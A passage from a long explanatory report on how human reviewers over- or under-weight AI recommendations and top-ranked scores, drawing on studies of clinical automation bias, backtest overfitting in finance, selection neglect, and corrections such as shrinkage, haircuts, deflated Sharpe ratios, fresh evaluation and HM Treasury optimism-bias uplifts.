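In cancer cases, the early-stage residents' accuracy fell from 92% to 48%. When the AI's estimate was wrong, their median confidence in it fell only from 4 to 3 on a five-point scale, while the advanced residents' fell from 5 to 1. The advanced residents could evidently tell when the AI was wrong. However, the residents read written descriptions instead of images and had AI estimates for every case, so this study can't show how well either group would have done alone.

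Studies of language models that give diagnoses have had similar results. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a randomized trial in which wrong advice from a language model misled physicians even though they had been trained to use AI. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation with 223 health professionals in which correct AI advice helped a great deal, but wrong advice lowered accuracy to well below its level without AI.

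*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) reports a randomized study that shows how easily researchers could exaggerate automation bias. Thirteen family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An AI listened to each consultation and produced possible diagnoses, but the doctor could see them in only about half.

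When the AI was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched its mistake 55.8% of the time if the doctor could see the AI's answer and 38.8% of the time if not. Only the difference of 17 percentage points could come from automation bias, and that difference was not statistically significant.

Doctors still did better overall with the AI, including the correct diagnosis among their top three in 74.6% of consultations, compared with 62.3% without it. The cases were deliberately difficult, the doctors without AI had no reference materials, and one of the study's three authors works for the system's manufacturer.

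### When doctors discount too much

Other studies find that doctors ignored advice that would have helped them. In the working paper by Nikhil Agarwal, Alex Moehring, Pranav Rajpurkar and Tobias Salz, quoted by Marginal Revolution, radiologists underweighted the AI's predictions and also failed to account for evidence that they and the AI had both used. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that unless radiologists can correct these mistakes, hospitals should usually give a case to either a radiologist or the AI, not both.

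In a randomized trial that Sánchez reviews, doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 74% for doctors with conventional resources. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, so the doctors with access to it would have scored 16 percentage points higher if they had copied its answers.

Underweighting is probably only one reason for this gap. Doctors with access to a chatbot may not see its best answer, because they have to decide what to ask and may leave out an important symptom. Some doctors in a later study pasted an entire case into the chatbot, while others asked narrower questions. GPT-4 is also an old model now, so the gap might be quite different with a current one.

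That later study shows that doctors will change their minds when they see a clear answer. In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025) showed 50 physicians a video of a patient with chest pain and asked them four questions. After the physicians saw or consulted GPT-4's answers, accuracy rose from 47% to 65% among those who watched a white male patient and from 63% to 80% among those who watched a Black female patient.

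Much of the improvement came from the first question. Only 12% of physicians initially gave the right answer, sending the patient to the emergency department. The researchers had prepared the AI's answer in advance. When they gave the same case to later versions of ChatGPT, these versions sometimes recommended a stress test within two or three days, which most physicians had initially chosen. The size of the improvement therefore depended on which answer the researchers had saved.

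Goh and colleagues also describe a trial on treatment decisions in which GPT-4 did improve doctors' performance, but doctors using the model did no better than the model alone. Doctors and AI can work well together on narrower tasks. Sánchez reports that in a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, AI support raised breast cancer detection from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women screened.

### Lists instead of a single answer

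In Sivaraman and colleagues' experiment, physicians who were shown two or three options could compare the top recommendation with its alternatives, but they chose a best-rated treatment only about as often as physicians without AI. They picked one of the displayed options more often than they otherwise would have (38.5% against 15.6%), whether those options were good or bad. Several complained that seeing conflicting treatments with similar estimates was confusing.

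A longer list can also make people more willing to change an existing plan. *Multiple Suggested Care Alternatives and Decision-Making of Primary Care Physicians* (Altinger, Maher and colleagues, 2025) presented 402 American physicians with two cases in which they could keep an existing plan or switch to a suggested alternative. They switched 44% of the time when they saw one alternative and 62% when they saw two or more. In a case about back pain, 30.5% switched from an opioid when they saw one alternative, compared with 55.2% for two, 58.8% for three and 55.2% for four.

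This contradicts a well-known earlier experiment by Redelmeier and Shafir, in which adding a second alternative reduced switching from 47% to 28%. Altinger's experiment didn't involve AI, and all the alternatives were similar drugs that the researchers considered appropriate. But if reviewers behave the same way, they could approve an AI's recommendation more often when it displays plan 12 next to plan 7, even though it has no better plan. If both plans were worth about 112 after shrinkage, the reviewer should still keep the reform that saves 115.

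People may also favour whatever comes first on a list. None of these studies measured this, which would require showing the same options in different orders and comparing the choices. Cusacovich and colleagues do report that the share of doctors who ranked the correct diagnosis first rose from 47.8% to 57.0% with the AI's list, though this improvement was less certain than the one in how often doctors ranked it in their top three.

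### How one group can make both mistakes

A doctor can follow AI advice too often when it is wrong and too rarely when it is right. The average weight the doctor gives to advice doesn't show this, because it doesn't measure how well the doctor tells good advice from bad.

Suppose an AI gives a reviewer 80 good recommendations, which the reviewer should follow, and 20 bad ones, which the reviewer should reject. The last row of the table uses the rates at which doctors allowed safe and unsafe doses in Festor and colleagues' simulation.

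| Doctor | Good advice followed | Bad advice followed | All advice followed | Right responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows everything | 100% | 100% | 100% | 80 |
| Follows 70% regardless of quality | 70% | 70% | 70% | 62 |
| Has some ability to tell them apart | 80% | 30% | 70% | 78 |
| Rates from the simulation | 71% | 17% | 60% | 73 |

The second and third doctors follow the same number of recommendations, but the third responds correctly 16 more times. The second rejects 24 good recommendations and follows 14 bad ones. Telling this doctor to be more sceptical would lead them to follow fewer bad recommendations but reject more good ones.

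Following every recommendation produces the most correct responses here, but counting correct responses treats every mistake as equally serious. If following a bad recommendation does five times as much harm as rejecting a good one, following every recommendation causes 100 units of harm, while responding at the rates from the simulation causes about 40.

In Festor and colleagues' study, whether doctors appeared to discount unsafe AI advice depended on what the researchers measured. The doctors were far more likely to stop unsafe doses than safe ones, so they could tell them apart. But the weight they gave the AI when adjusting their own prescriptions did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe advice. A doctor may refuse to let a machine give an extreme dose and still move partway towards it. If the weight is constant, more extreme advice moves the prescription further. On average,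 doctors moved their vasopressor doses by 0.08 micrograms per kilogram per minute after unsafe advice and by 0.01 after safe advice, although they moved their fluid doses less after unsafe advice.

### Which studies tested a selected option

Only a few of these studies concern advice that an AI chose for its high score.

| Study | What doctors saw | Was it the best of several scored options? |
|---|---|---|
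| Nagendran and colleagues | The AI Clinician's doses | Yes |
| Sivaraman and colleagues | The treatment with the lowest estimated death rate | Yes, for physicians who saw one recommendation |
| Festor and colleagues | Doses invented by the researchers | No, but doctors thought it was an AI's recommendation |
| Cusacovich and colleagues | A list of possible diagnoses | No, the AI showed several |
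| Goh and colleagues | A language model's answers | No |
| Dratsch and colleagues | A suggested rating for each mammogram | No |
| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues | An estimated risk of cancer | No |
| Agarwal and colleagues | AI predictions for radiology cases | No |
| Altinger and colleagues | Suitable drugs drawn at random from a list | No |

The studies of single predictions show how readily doctors trust AI, but a wrong mammogram rating isn't an overstatement caused by picking the highest of several estimates. An AI's most likely diagnosis is picked that way, so if its probabilities contain errors, the highest will tend to be too high. To test whether doctors allow for this, a study would have to show them the AI's probability and ask for their own.

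Even the two studies of selected treatments measured only which doses or treatments doctors chose. Neither measured how many lives the doctors expected the recommendation to save, or varied how many treatments the AI had ranked below it. A doctor in Sivaraman's experiment who chose a neighbouring treatment instead of the AI's had discounted its choice, but might still have believed its estimate of the death rate.

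## Financial decision support

Researchers can measure overstatement more easily in finance than in medicine, where nobody can observe how a sepsis patient would have fared on a different dose. With price data, they can calculate what an investment strategy would have earned last year, even if no one followed it. They can therefore compare the figure that led someone to choose a strategy with what the strategy earned afterwards, for hundreds of strategies at once.

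The first figure usually comes from a backtest, which calculates what a strategy would have earned at past prices. Suppose a bank's software backtests 200 trading rules and the bank offers its clients the one with the highest result. Each rule is a candidate, its backtest result is its score, and its true value is what it will earn on average once clients invest.

Investors often summarise a backtest with the Sharpe ratio, which is a strategy's average return above that of cash, divided by the standard deviation of its returns. A strategy that beats cash by 6 percentage points a year, with a standard deviation of 10 points, has a Sharpe ratio of 0.6. The chance error in an annual Sharpe ratio has a standard deviation of roughly 1 divided by the square root of the number of years tested, so it is about 1 after one year and 0.2 after 25. Luck can therefore strongly affect the results of a short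 backtest. If someone tries seven worthless strategies over two years, the best of them will have a ratio of about 1 on average.

### How far strategies fall short

Investment banks sell rule-based strategies, often called alternative beta, that try to profit from known patterns such as the tendency of rising prices to keep rising. *Quantifying Backtest Overfitting in Alternative Beta Strategies* (Suhonen, Lennkh and Perez, 2016) compared the backtests of 215 of these strategies with their results after launch and found a median fall of 73% in the Sharpe ratio. *Live Performance of Alternative Beta Products* (LeCompte) gives the median ratios as 1.20 in the backtests and 0.31 in live trading.

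Liu (2026), in *Evaluating Structured Strategy Backtests*, found a similar fall between the last year of each backtest and the first year of live trading among 1,694 strategies from ten institutions. Liu works for an asset manager, which supplied the data. The returns don't include trading costs, so investors would have earned less than the live figures.

Academic journals also select strategies, because they mostly publish patterns that look strong in past data. McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, studied 97 company characteristics that researchers had found to predict stock returns. For most characteristics, they calculated the profit from buying the fifth of stocks with the highest predicted returns and betting against the fifth with the lowest. They calculated this profit separately for the period the original study covered, the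 time between the end of that period and publication, and the years after publication.

| Strategies | Measure | Original figure | Later figure | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 97 predictors, before publication | Average monthly return | 0.582% | 0.432% | 26% |
| The same predictors, after publication | Average monthly return | 0.582% | 0.245% | 58% |
| 215 bank strategies (Suhonen and colleagues) | Median Sharpe ratio | 1.20 | 0.31 | 73% |
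| 1,694 marketed strategies (Liu) | Average yearly return, scaled to equal risk | 4.1% | 1.0% | 76% |

Besides these average shortfalls, a reviewer needs to know whether a better backtest predicts better results. *All that glitters is not gold* (Wiecki, Campbell and colleagues, 2016) examined 888 trading algorithms from Quantopian, a website where people wrote and backtested their own. Differences in the backtested Sharpe ratio explained less than 2.5% of the differences in later performance. Algorithms whose writers had run more backtests also fell further short of their backtested performance.

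The first result is less damaging to backtests than it sounds, because some of the later records covered only about six months. An annual Sharpe ratio estimated from six months of returns has a standard error of about 1.4. If the algorithms' true ratios had a standard deviation of 0.5, even a perfect prediction of them would explain only about 11% of the variation in six-month results.

Liu's estimate is more useful for setting a discount because it is a slope, and noise in the later results doesn't bias a slope. Among strategies of the same type launched in the same year, one with a backtest return 10 points higher earned about 1.4 points more in its first live year, after Liu adjusted for earlier record, volatility and age. A reviewer who used this slope as the reliability would discount a strategy's lead over similar strategies by 86%.

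This slope doesn't prove that anyone tuned the backtests to look good. A one-year Sharpe ratio is so noisy that chance error alone would produce a slope of 0.137 if the true ratios had a standard deviation of about 0.4. But chance error wouldn't change the average of a group that nobody had selected, so the fall in the average from 4.1% to 1.0% needs another explanation.

### Selection and other causes

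Part of the shortfall after publication may come from traders who read the research and copy the strategy. If many people buy the same stocks, they push up prices and reduce the profit left for anyone else. This would happen even if the original estimate had been accurate.

McLean and Pontiff separated the two causes by using the gap before publication, which lasted 56 months on average. Few traders knew about a predictor during that gap, so copying should have had little effect. Some traders may have seen the research early, so the 26% fall is an upper limit on the effect of selection and other statistical biases, and the remaining 32 percentage points are a lower limit on the effect of publication.

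Their other results support the idea that traders copied the strategies. After publication, trading in the relevant stocks rose, and so did bets against stocks with low predicted returns. Profits after publication were lower for predictors that were cheap to trade on. However, Liu describes a 2022 study by Falck and colleagues that attributed most of a 43% decline after publication to overfitting (choosing rules that fit accidents in the past data). Researchers still disagree about how much of the decline comes from selection.

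The 58% fall would be a poor guide to how much to discount an AI's recommendation to outsource an organisation's payroll. Much of the fall may come from competition between traders, but other organisations can outsource their payroll too without using up the savings.

The bank strategies fell further than the published predictors did before publication, and one reason may be that their backtests were shorter. The backtests averaged 10.7 years, according to Mathematical Investor's *Backtest overfitting in smart beta investments* (2017), compared with about 27 years for the original studies of the predictors. If true Sharpe ratios average zero and have a standard deviation of 0.3, shrinkage would reduce a 27-year result by 29% and a 10.7-year result by 51%.

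Tuning could explain some of the rest. If a bank tries 50 versions of one strategy and keeps the best, most of its lead over the others is luck. This explanation fits Suhonen and colleagues' finding that performance fell further for more complex strategies, which have more settings to adjust.

Banks may also launch strategies after an unusually good period for that type of investment. Liu measured how well similar strategies had done in the year before each launch, relative to their long-run average. Strategies launched in the weakest fifth of conditions later beat their backtests by about 0.8 points, while those launched in the strongest two-fifths fell short by about 3.5 to 4.5 points. A good year for one type of strategy raises every backtest of that type, much as one optimistic energy forecast raises the scores of all 16 cost-cutting plans.

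Liu concludes that backtests mostly reflect these shared conditions rather than the merits of the particular strategy. When Liu measured live returns relative to those of similar strategies, the slope fell from 0.137 to 0.034. But the two slopes aren't fully comparable, because Liu scaled only the original returns to a volatility of 10% a year. Leaving the relative returns unscaled would lower the second slope if most strategies were less volatile than that.

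Records can also leave out the worst failures. *Banks shelving alternative beta products at increasing pace*, an article on the trade site Risk.net, reports that the Sharpe ratios of strategies banks had since retired fell by 90% after launch. A reviewer who checked only the strategies still on sale would underestimate how far a new one is likely to fall short.

### Discounts that grow with the number of tries

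Investors often call a discount on a backtest a haircut. In *Backtesting*, Harvey and Liu (2015) calculate one from the number of strategies tried. In their example, the best of 200 independent strategies has a Sharpe ratio of 0.75 over 20 years of monthly returns.

1. Multiply the ratio by the square root of the number of years: 0.75 × √20 = 3.35. This is how many standard errors the result is from zero.
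2. Find the chance that one worthless strategy would do at least this well, or this badly. It is about 0.0008.
3. Find the chance that at least one of 200 worthless strategies would do so: 1 − (1 − 0.0008)²⁰⁰, or about 0.15.
4. Find the Sharpe ratio that would have a 0.15 chance of arising if someone had tried only one strategy. It is 0.32.

The haircut is therefore 57%. Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, offer a different correction for the same problem. It compares the backtest with the ratio that the best of many worthless strategies would be expected to show. *Deflated Sharpe Ratio* (2018), a tutorial with computer code, gives the formula as

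**deflated Sharpe ratio = Φ[(SR − SR₀) × √(T − 1) / √(1 − skew × SR + (kurtosis − 1)/4 × SR²)]**

SR is the backtested ratio, SR₀ is the ratio expected from luck alone, and T is the number of periods in the backtest. Both ratios are per period, here a month. Φ converts the result into a probability using the bell curve. Skew and kurtosis describe the shape of the returns and are 0 and 3 for a bell curve.

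In the 200-strategy example, each annual ratio has a chance error of about 0.22, and the largest of 200 draws from a bell curve is about 2.75 standard deviations above the mean. Luck alone would therefore produce a best annual ratio of about 0.61. The deflated Sharpe ratio is 73%, meaning a strategy with a true ratio of 0.61 would score below 0.75 about 73% of the time. Analysts usually want at least 95% before they rule out luck. If the strategy made steady small gains and occasional large losses, with a skew of −2 and a kurtosis of 10, the deflated Sharpe ratio would fall to 69%.

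The table applies both methods to the same backtested ratio of 0.75, with different numbers of tries.

| Strategies tried | Ratio after Harvey and Liu's haircut | Best ratio expected from luck | Deflated Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0 | over 99% |
| 10 | 0.59 | 0.34 | 96% |
| 50 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 86% |
| 200 | 0.32 | 0.61 | 73% |
| 1,000 | 0.13 | 0.72 | 54% |

These two discounts grow with the number of tries, while the shrinkage formula gives the same discount however many candidates the winner beat. The methods differ because these two measure how surprising the winner's result would be if every strategy were worthless. The 0.32 expresses that surprise as a Sharpe ratio, so a reviewer shouldn't treat it as a forecast of what the strategy will earn.

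The reviewer needs a prior to make a forecast. If true ratios average zero and have a standard deviation of 0.2, the reliability of a 20-year backtest is 0.44, and the best estimate for this strategy is 0.33 whether the bank tried 10 strategies or 1,000. That estimate is close to Harvey and Liu's 0.32 only by coincidence. It would be 0.13 if the standard deviation were 0.1, and 0.48 if it were 0.3.

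Reviewers rarely know this standard deviation, but the number of strategies tried can help them estimate it. If it were 0.2, the best of 1,000 strategies would have a backtested ratio of about 0.97. If a bank tried 1,000 and the best reached only 0.75, that is hardly better than luck would produce. This suggests that the strategies barely differ in quality and that the reviewer should discount the winner much more heavily.

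Harvey and Liu's method also discounts weak results more heavily than strong ones, while shrinkage towards zero takes the same percentage off every result. For 200 tries on 20 years of data, their calculation takes 29% off a Sharpe ratio of 1.0, 57% off 0.75 and nearly everything off 0.5. Harvey and Liu argue that the best results are probably real and that investors should throw out the marginal ones. This makes sense if most strategies are worthless and a few are very good, but less sense if the strategies' true values follow a single bell curve.

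How much a reviewer should discount a top-ranked strategy depends on which errors the reviewer most wants to avoid. In Harvey and Liu's example, five of six strategies look statistically significant when tested separately. The strictest method multiplies every p-value by six and leaves only one significant. A second method, which lowers the multiplier as it moves down the list, leaves two. Both methods are designed to avoid even one false discovery, which Harvey and Liu think suits a space mission, where a single failed part could be catastrophic. A third method limits the share of discoveries that are false and leaves four significant, which may suit an asset manager who can tolerate some mistakes.

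All these calculations require the number of tries, which the reviewer may not know. Harvey and Liu mention that researchers have documented at least 316 factors that might explain stock returns, but thousands more could have gone unreported. Counting every try can also make the haircut too large. If the bank's 200 rules are slight variations on a few ideas, their results will rise and fall together, so the search had fewer than 200 independent chances of a lucky result.

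Liu proposes a haircut that depends on market conditions instead of the number of tries. The formula multiplies the backtest return by 0.137, then subtracts 5 percentage points for each standard deviation by which similar strategies had recently beaten their long-run average. If a strategy returned 12% in the backtest and similar strategies had recently been 1.5 standard deviations above their average, its expected return would be 1.6% − 7.5%, or about −6%.

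The idea is sensible, but the 5 looks too large. If market conditions follow a bell curve, the strongest and weakest fifths are about 2.8 standard deviations apart on average. Liu's results for those groups differ by about 5 points, which is less than 2 points per standard deviation. Using 2 instead of 5 would give an expected return of about −1%. Even −1% may be too low, because strategies launched in good conditions tend to have higher backtests, and the formula has already removed most of the backtest return.

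### Whether investors make the discount

Professional investors say they discount backtests. Harvey and Liu describe halving the reported Sharpe ratio as common practice, and *Banks shelving alternative beta products at increasing pace* also says that investors typically allow for a 50% fall. For the median bank strategy, halving would lower the ratio from 1.20 to 0.60, but the strategy went on to achieve 0.31, so halving would have made about two-thirds of the needed correction.

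Before they were published, the predictors lost at most 26% to selection, so halving would have been too harsh. A fixed discount also treats a 25-year backtest the same as a two-year one. But these investors at least expect a shortfall, and reasonably so, since they often see new backtests and can watch how the strategies perform afterwards.

People who choose investment funds seem to discount much less. Koehler and Mercer (2009), in *Selection Neglect in Mutual Fund Advertisements*, found that the median performance rank of the funds companies advertised was between the 79th and 100th percentile. If companies had picked funds at random, it would have been close to the 50th.

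Koehler and Mercer then tested how people respond to such advertisements. Both novice investors and financial professionals treated the advertised returns as if nobody had selected them, unless the advertisement made the selection plain. In another experiment, about a large, well-known company, a simple cue about the wider set of funds reduced the error. People's skill at statistical reasoning also made a difference. Koehler and Mercer conclude that people generally overlook the set an example came from, even though they understand how selection works. This matches the laboratory finding that people often don't think about evidence they can't see.

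Suppose a company runs 30 funds whose managers have no skill, and each fund's return differs from the market's only by chance, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points a year. The best fund will beat the market by about 10 points on average, and the company can truthfully advertise that result. A company with only one such fund would have about a one-in-forty chance of doing so well. An investor who is unsure how much skill managers have should therefore be less impressed when the first company advertises a 10-point lead than when the second does.

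An investor who knew that managers have no skill could ignore both advertisements. But people find it hard to ignore past returns even when they see every option. In *Persistence is futile*, Weiss-Cohen, Newall and Ayton (2021) asked 1,600 people to choose between two simulated funds 60 times. Each fund earned the return of the US stock market plus random noise, and one charged higher fees. Participants saw how the funds performed after each choice, and their pay depended on the returns.

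A fund's lead in one month did not predict its performance in the next, so participants should have given it zero weight and always chosen the cheaper fund. Instead, they kept chasing past returns through all 60 decisions, treating noise as evidence of quality. Selection neglect can't explain this mistake, because no one had hidden a weaker fund from them. An advertisement for a company's best fund can encourage both errors.

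Weiss-Cohen and colleagues also describe an experiment by Choi and colleagues in which Harvard staff chose among four funds that all tracked the same index of large US companies. Differences in the funds' past returns couldn't reflect skill at picking stocks, but these educated and financially literate participants still favoured the funds with higher past returns, which also had higher fees.

In an older experiment, reported in 1985, Meir Statman and Tyzoon Tyebjee found that people who reviewed proposed capital projects did adjust for optimistic forecasts. This conflicts with Koehler and Mercer's results less than it seems to, because people have more reason to question a project forecast than a fund's past return. A forecast usually comes from someone who wants the project approved, and most of the financial officers in Rasmusen's survey already believed that such forecasts were too high,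 whereas a past return is a true figure.

If this explanation is right, how much reviewers discount an AI's score may depend on whether they see it as a forecast by an interested party or as a neutral calculation. A reviewer who sees the score as neutral might not discount it at all. None of these experiments tested how people interpret an AI's score.

### Experiments with AI investment advice

Recent experiments show how people value and follow AI advice about money, but they don't measure whether people allow for selection. In *Overvaluing Algorithmic Advice* (Hanaki, Mao and colleagues, 2026), participants saw charts of a year's prices for unnamed US stocks and forecast each stock's price 30 days ahead. They then stated the most they would pay for advice, from 0 to 10 points. Some could buy forecasts from a machine-learning algorithm, some from professional analysts and some from students.

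For each chart, a computer drew a random price for the advice. Participants bought the advice at that price if it was no higher than the maximum they had stated, so they had no reason to overstate or understate what the advice was worth to them. They generally lost one point for each percentage point of error in their forecast, so advice that cost 5 points was worth buying only if it brought their forecast at least 5 percentage points closer to the real price.

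Participants were willing to pay the most for the algorithm's forecasts and relied on them as heavily as on the analysts'. But the algorithm's forecasts were the least accurate of the three in this experiment, and their benefit didn't cover their cost. In a second experiment, participants got more frequent and detailed feedback, including how much they had gained or lost by buying advice, but they still overpaid. They responded mainly to whether the advice had improved their accuracy, and too little to whether the improvement was worth the price.

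Studies differ on whether people favour algorithms or humans for financial advice. Hanaki and colleagues cite a 2009 study in which people gave less weight to an algorithm's stock forecasts than to a human's. In a 2023 study, people who delegated their investment decisions preferred algorithms to human experts but were willing to pay about the same for either.

In the Hanaki experiments, the algorithm forecast every stock that participants saw, and nobody picked a forecast for being high. Selecting the highest forecasts would make the overvaluation much worse. Suppose an algorithm forecasts next month's return for 500 stocks. Their true expected returns have a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, and the forecast errors have a standard deviation of 8. The stock with the highest forecast will appear about 24 points better than average but will be only about 0.4 points better. A person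 who moved 40% of the way from the average to this forecast, as people typically do with advice, would still expect an advantage of almost 10 points.

Hanaki and colleagues also describe a 2025 field experiment by Yang and colleagues, in which bank customers were more likely to follow advice from a human and an AI working together than from an AI alone, particularly about high-risk investments. The experiment compared sources of advice, so it doesn't show whether customers would discount an investment more if they knew it had ranked first among many. A human adviser who simply passed on an AI's top choice could make customers less sceptical without making the estimated return more accurate.

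People can also become less willing to follow good advice. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, asked people to make a series of personal finance decisions with an AI's help. The AI advised some participants on every decision. The researchers told the others that it would advise selectively, and it sometimes gave them no advice. The advice was always appropriate, and participants never learned whether they or the AI had been right.

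People who considered themselves financially expert accepted less of the advice as the experiment went on, even though the AI made no mistakes. Their acceptance fell less when the AI sometimes gave no advice, apparently because repeatedly comparing its advice with their own judgement tired them. People who considered themselves less expert tended to accept less advice from this selective AI. Fatigue can therefore make a reviewer discount an AI's recommendations more, even without evidence that its scores are too high.

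The researchers chose at random when the AI would stay silent, so the advice it gave was no better or worse than the advice it withheld. A real system might speak only when its estimated gain is large. Those estimates would be too high on average, for the same reason that the best of many scores tends to be too high. Reviewers should therefore discount such a system's advice more, but experienced reviewers will discount it less if they accept more of it because the system interrupts them less often.

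## What helps reviewers discount correctly

An organisation can correct the AI's number before the reviewer sees it, or try to help the reviewer discount it with a warning or a new display. Statistical analysis can show whether the corrected numbers are right on average, but finding out whether a warning or display helps requires experiments. Most of the relevant experiments measured how often people followed advice, not how much they discounted it.

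### Correcting the score before anyone sees it

The most direct remedy is for the AI to shrink all 16 scores, rank the plans by the shrunken scores, and show the reviewer 112.5 for plan 7 instead of 125. The reviewer then doesn't need to know statistics or how many plans the AI searched. But the reviewer may discount the corrected score again.

Correcting the scores without telling the reviewer could end nearly all approvals. Suppose a plan has a raw score of 140 and a corrected score of 120. The reviewer should approve it over the reform that saves 115. But a reviewer who is used to halving every plan's lead over the average, and doesn't know the score has been corrected, will halve the lead again, value the plan at 110 and reject it. This reviewer would approve a plan only if its raw score were above 160, which the best of 16 reaches about once in 5,700 searches. The right rule approves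 about one recommendation in four.

A label showing that a figure has already been corrected could keep reviewers from discounting it again. It might read "Expected saving: 112.5, already lowered from 125 because top scores tend to be too high". It could also give reviewers a way to check the correction, such as the share of past plans that beat their corrected figures, which should be about half.

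The closest evidence on such labels comes from *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025). Two of the three also worked on the radiology study described earlier. They asked people to judge whether statements were true, with help from GPT-4o. They first calibrated the AI's scores, so that about 80% of the statements with a score of 80% were true. Shrunk savings estimates are calibrated in the same sense. The researchers told participants that the scores were calibrated and tested whether they understood.

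People still gave the scores too little weight. When the screen showed a 24% chance that a statement was true, calling it false would have been right 76% of the time, but participants were right only 73% of the time. When it showed an 81% chance, they were right 78% of the time instead of 81%.

Agarwal and colleagues estimate that almost all of the problem came from participants' overconfidence in their own information. In the first stage, 29% of the statements that participants called definitely false were true. The participants didn't particularly distrust the AI. A reviewer could therefore believe the label on plan 7 and still move too far from 112.5 after reading the plan. Asking reviewers for a specific reason for each change might help more than giving them further assurances about the number.

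If an organisation leaves the score at 125 and relies on reviewers to halve its lead, the approach may become less effective over time. Agarwal and colleagues considered a similar idea, exaggerating the AI's assessments to offset people's weak response to them. They warn that the benefit could wear off as people learn that the figures aren't calibrated.

### Evaluating the winner again

A fresh evaluation scores the chosen plan with data or judges that played no part in choosing it. For the cost-cutting plans, it could work like this:

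1. Before the search, set aside some of the accounts, or name judges who will take no part in it.
2. Let the AI score the 16 plans on the remaining data and commit to one.
3. Score that plan and the existing reform on the accounts set aside. If people do the scoring, don't show them the AI's score.
4. Combine the new score with the corrected estimate.
5. Set aside different data for the next search.

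The fourth step matters because the new score is also noisy. If its error has a standard deviation of 10, it should get half as much weight as the corrected estimate of 112.5, which has a typical error of 7.1. The combined estimate is then (2 × 112.5 + new score) / 3. It exceeds 115 only if the new score is above 120, which would happen about 27% of the time. If plan 7 fails and the AI offers a runner-up that first scored 118, the runner-up needs a new score above 127, because its corrected estimate is only 109.

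By these figures, the check raises the expected saving by about $700 a year, because it sometimes gives the reviewer good reason to switch from the existing reform, which they would otherwise keep. Even a perfect check would add only about $1,750 a year. A reviewer who ignores the formula and approves plan 7 whenever its new score is above 115 still gets about four-fifths of the $700.

A month of an accountant's time would probably cost more than that, but the same check could easily pay for itself on a plan a hundred times as large. *The Green Book 2026* (HM Treasury, 2026), the British government's guide to appraising public projects, similarly recommends matching the effort spent on a proposal to its scale, cost, complexity and risk.

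When data are scarce, setting some aside for a check makes the original choice less accurate. Hu and Tang avoided this by checking with 64 new questions. But new data can't remove an error that both evaluations share, such as a mistake in the energy forecast.

Agarwal and colleagues also checked their own work with a fresh evaluation. From 45,030 judgements by 1,501 people, they calculated which way of dividing cases between people and the AI would be most accurate, and predicted that it would get 75.1% right. With new participants, it got 74.9% right. The small drop makes sense because so many judgements left little noise to inflate the estimate.

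The second test also included the arrangement everyone had used in the first, in which people judged every statement with the AI's help. Its accuracy fell further, from 73.5% to 72.3%, even though nobody had selected it for doing well. Something else must have changed between the two tests, and the researchers suggest differences in the participants or in how they learned to use the AI. This is a good reason to score the existing reform on the new data too, because a change that affects both plans equally won't affect the comparison.

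### Standing reductions from past projects

When nobody can estimate the noise in a forecast, an organisation can look at how far similar forecasts missed in the past. Under HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance* on optimism bias, appraisers adjust a project's estimated costs, benefits and duration using data from past or similar projects. If they don't have good data, they use generic percentages, known as uplifts because they raise the estimated cost or duration. HM Treasury's *Supplementary Green Book Guidance* gives these ranges:

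| Type of project | Added to duration | Added to capital cost |
|---|---|---|
| Standard buildings | 1–4% | 2–24% |
| Non-standard buildings | 2–39% | 4–51% |
| Standard civil engineering | 1–20% | 3–44% |
| Non-standard civil engineering | 3–25% | 6–66% |
| Equipment and development | 10–54% | 10–200% |
| Outsourcing | – | 0–41% (operating cost) |

The upper figures are the average past errors at the outline business case, an early stage of planning. A non-standard building estimated to cost £10 million would therefore go into the appraisal at up to £15.1 million.

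Transport planners use a more detailed version called reference class forecasting, which is based on the whole range of past overruns instead of just the average. *Procedures for Dealing with Optimism Bias in Transport Planning* (Flyvbjerg, 2004) gives rail projects a budget uplift of 40% for about a 50% chance of going over the adjusted budget, or 57% for about a 20% chance. The corresponding uplifts for roads are 15% and 32%. The Department for Transport's *Updating the evidence behind the optimism bias uplifts for transport appraisals* draws on a much larger sample and also covers benefits, operating costs and schedules.

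A standing reduction corrects for every cause of past shortfalls, including selection, without anyone needing to separate them. But a single percentage is wrong for most individual plans. If past winners scored 125 and saved 112.5, the organisation might take 10% off every score. A plan that scores 140 would then count as 126, although the best estimate is 120, and one that scores 110 would count as 99 instead of 105. The percentage also becomes too small if the AI starts searching 64 plans instead of 16. The average winner would then score 133.1 and count as 119.8, but would save only 116.6.

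Proposers who know about a standing reduction can also cancel it by inflating their claims. If reviewers always take off 10%, a department that wants credit for 125 can claim 139. Updating the percentage doesn't solve this unless everyone exaggerates equally. Suppose every plan really saves 112.5, but half the departments honestly report 125 and half report 139. The average shortfall is now about 15%, so the organisation raises its reduction to match. The honest plans then count as about 107 and the exaggerated ones as about 118, so reviewers approve only the exaggerated plans, even though every plan is worth less than the existing reform.

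This calculation does not measure how departments respond to the Treasury's uplifts. But the Department for Transport lists strategic misrepresentation and economic incentives, along with optimism, among the possible causes of underestimated costs. One defence is to keep a separate record for each proposer, so that those who exaggerate face larger reductions.

Large uplifts can also waste money. isurv's *Construction contingencies in infrastructure* describes how planners for the second phase of HS2, a British high-speed railway, applied the upper figures across the whole route only as a first step, because setting aside too much for overruns would divert public money from other projects.

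### Telling reviewers about the search

If an organisation can't correct the scores, it can give reviewers the information they need to do so themselves. The number of plans is often the least useful piece of information, because a reviewer who knows how much ordinary plans save can usually ignore it.

The spread of the scores is more useful, because a reviewer who also has repeat scores for the same plans can use it to estimate the scores' reliability. The runner-up's score doesn't change the discount on plan 7, which stays at 12.5, but it can help the reviewer choose between the plans. If plan 12 scored 124, plan 7 has only about a 52% chance of being the better plan, so the reviewer might reasonably prefer whichever is easier to carry out.

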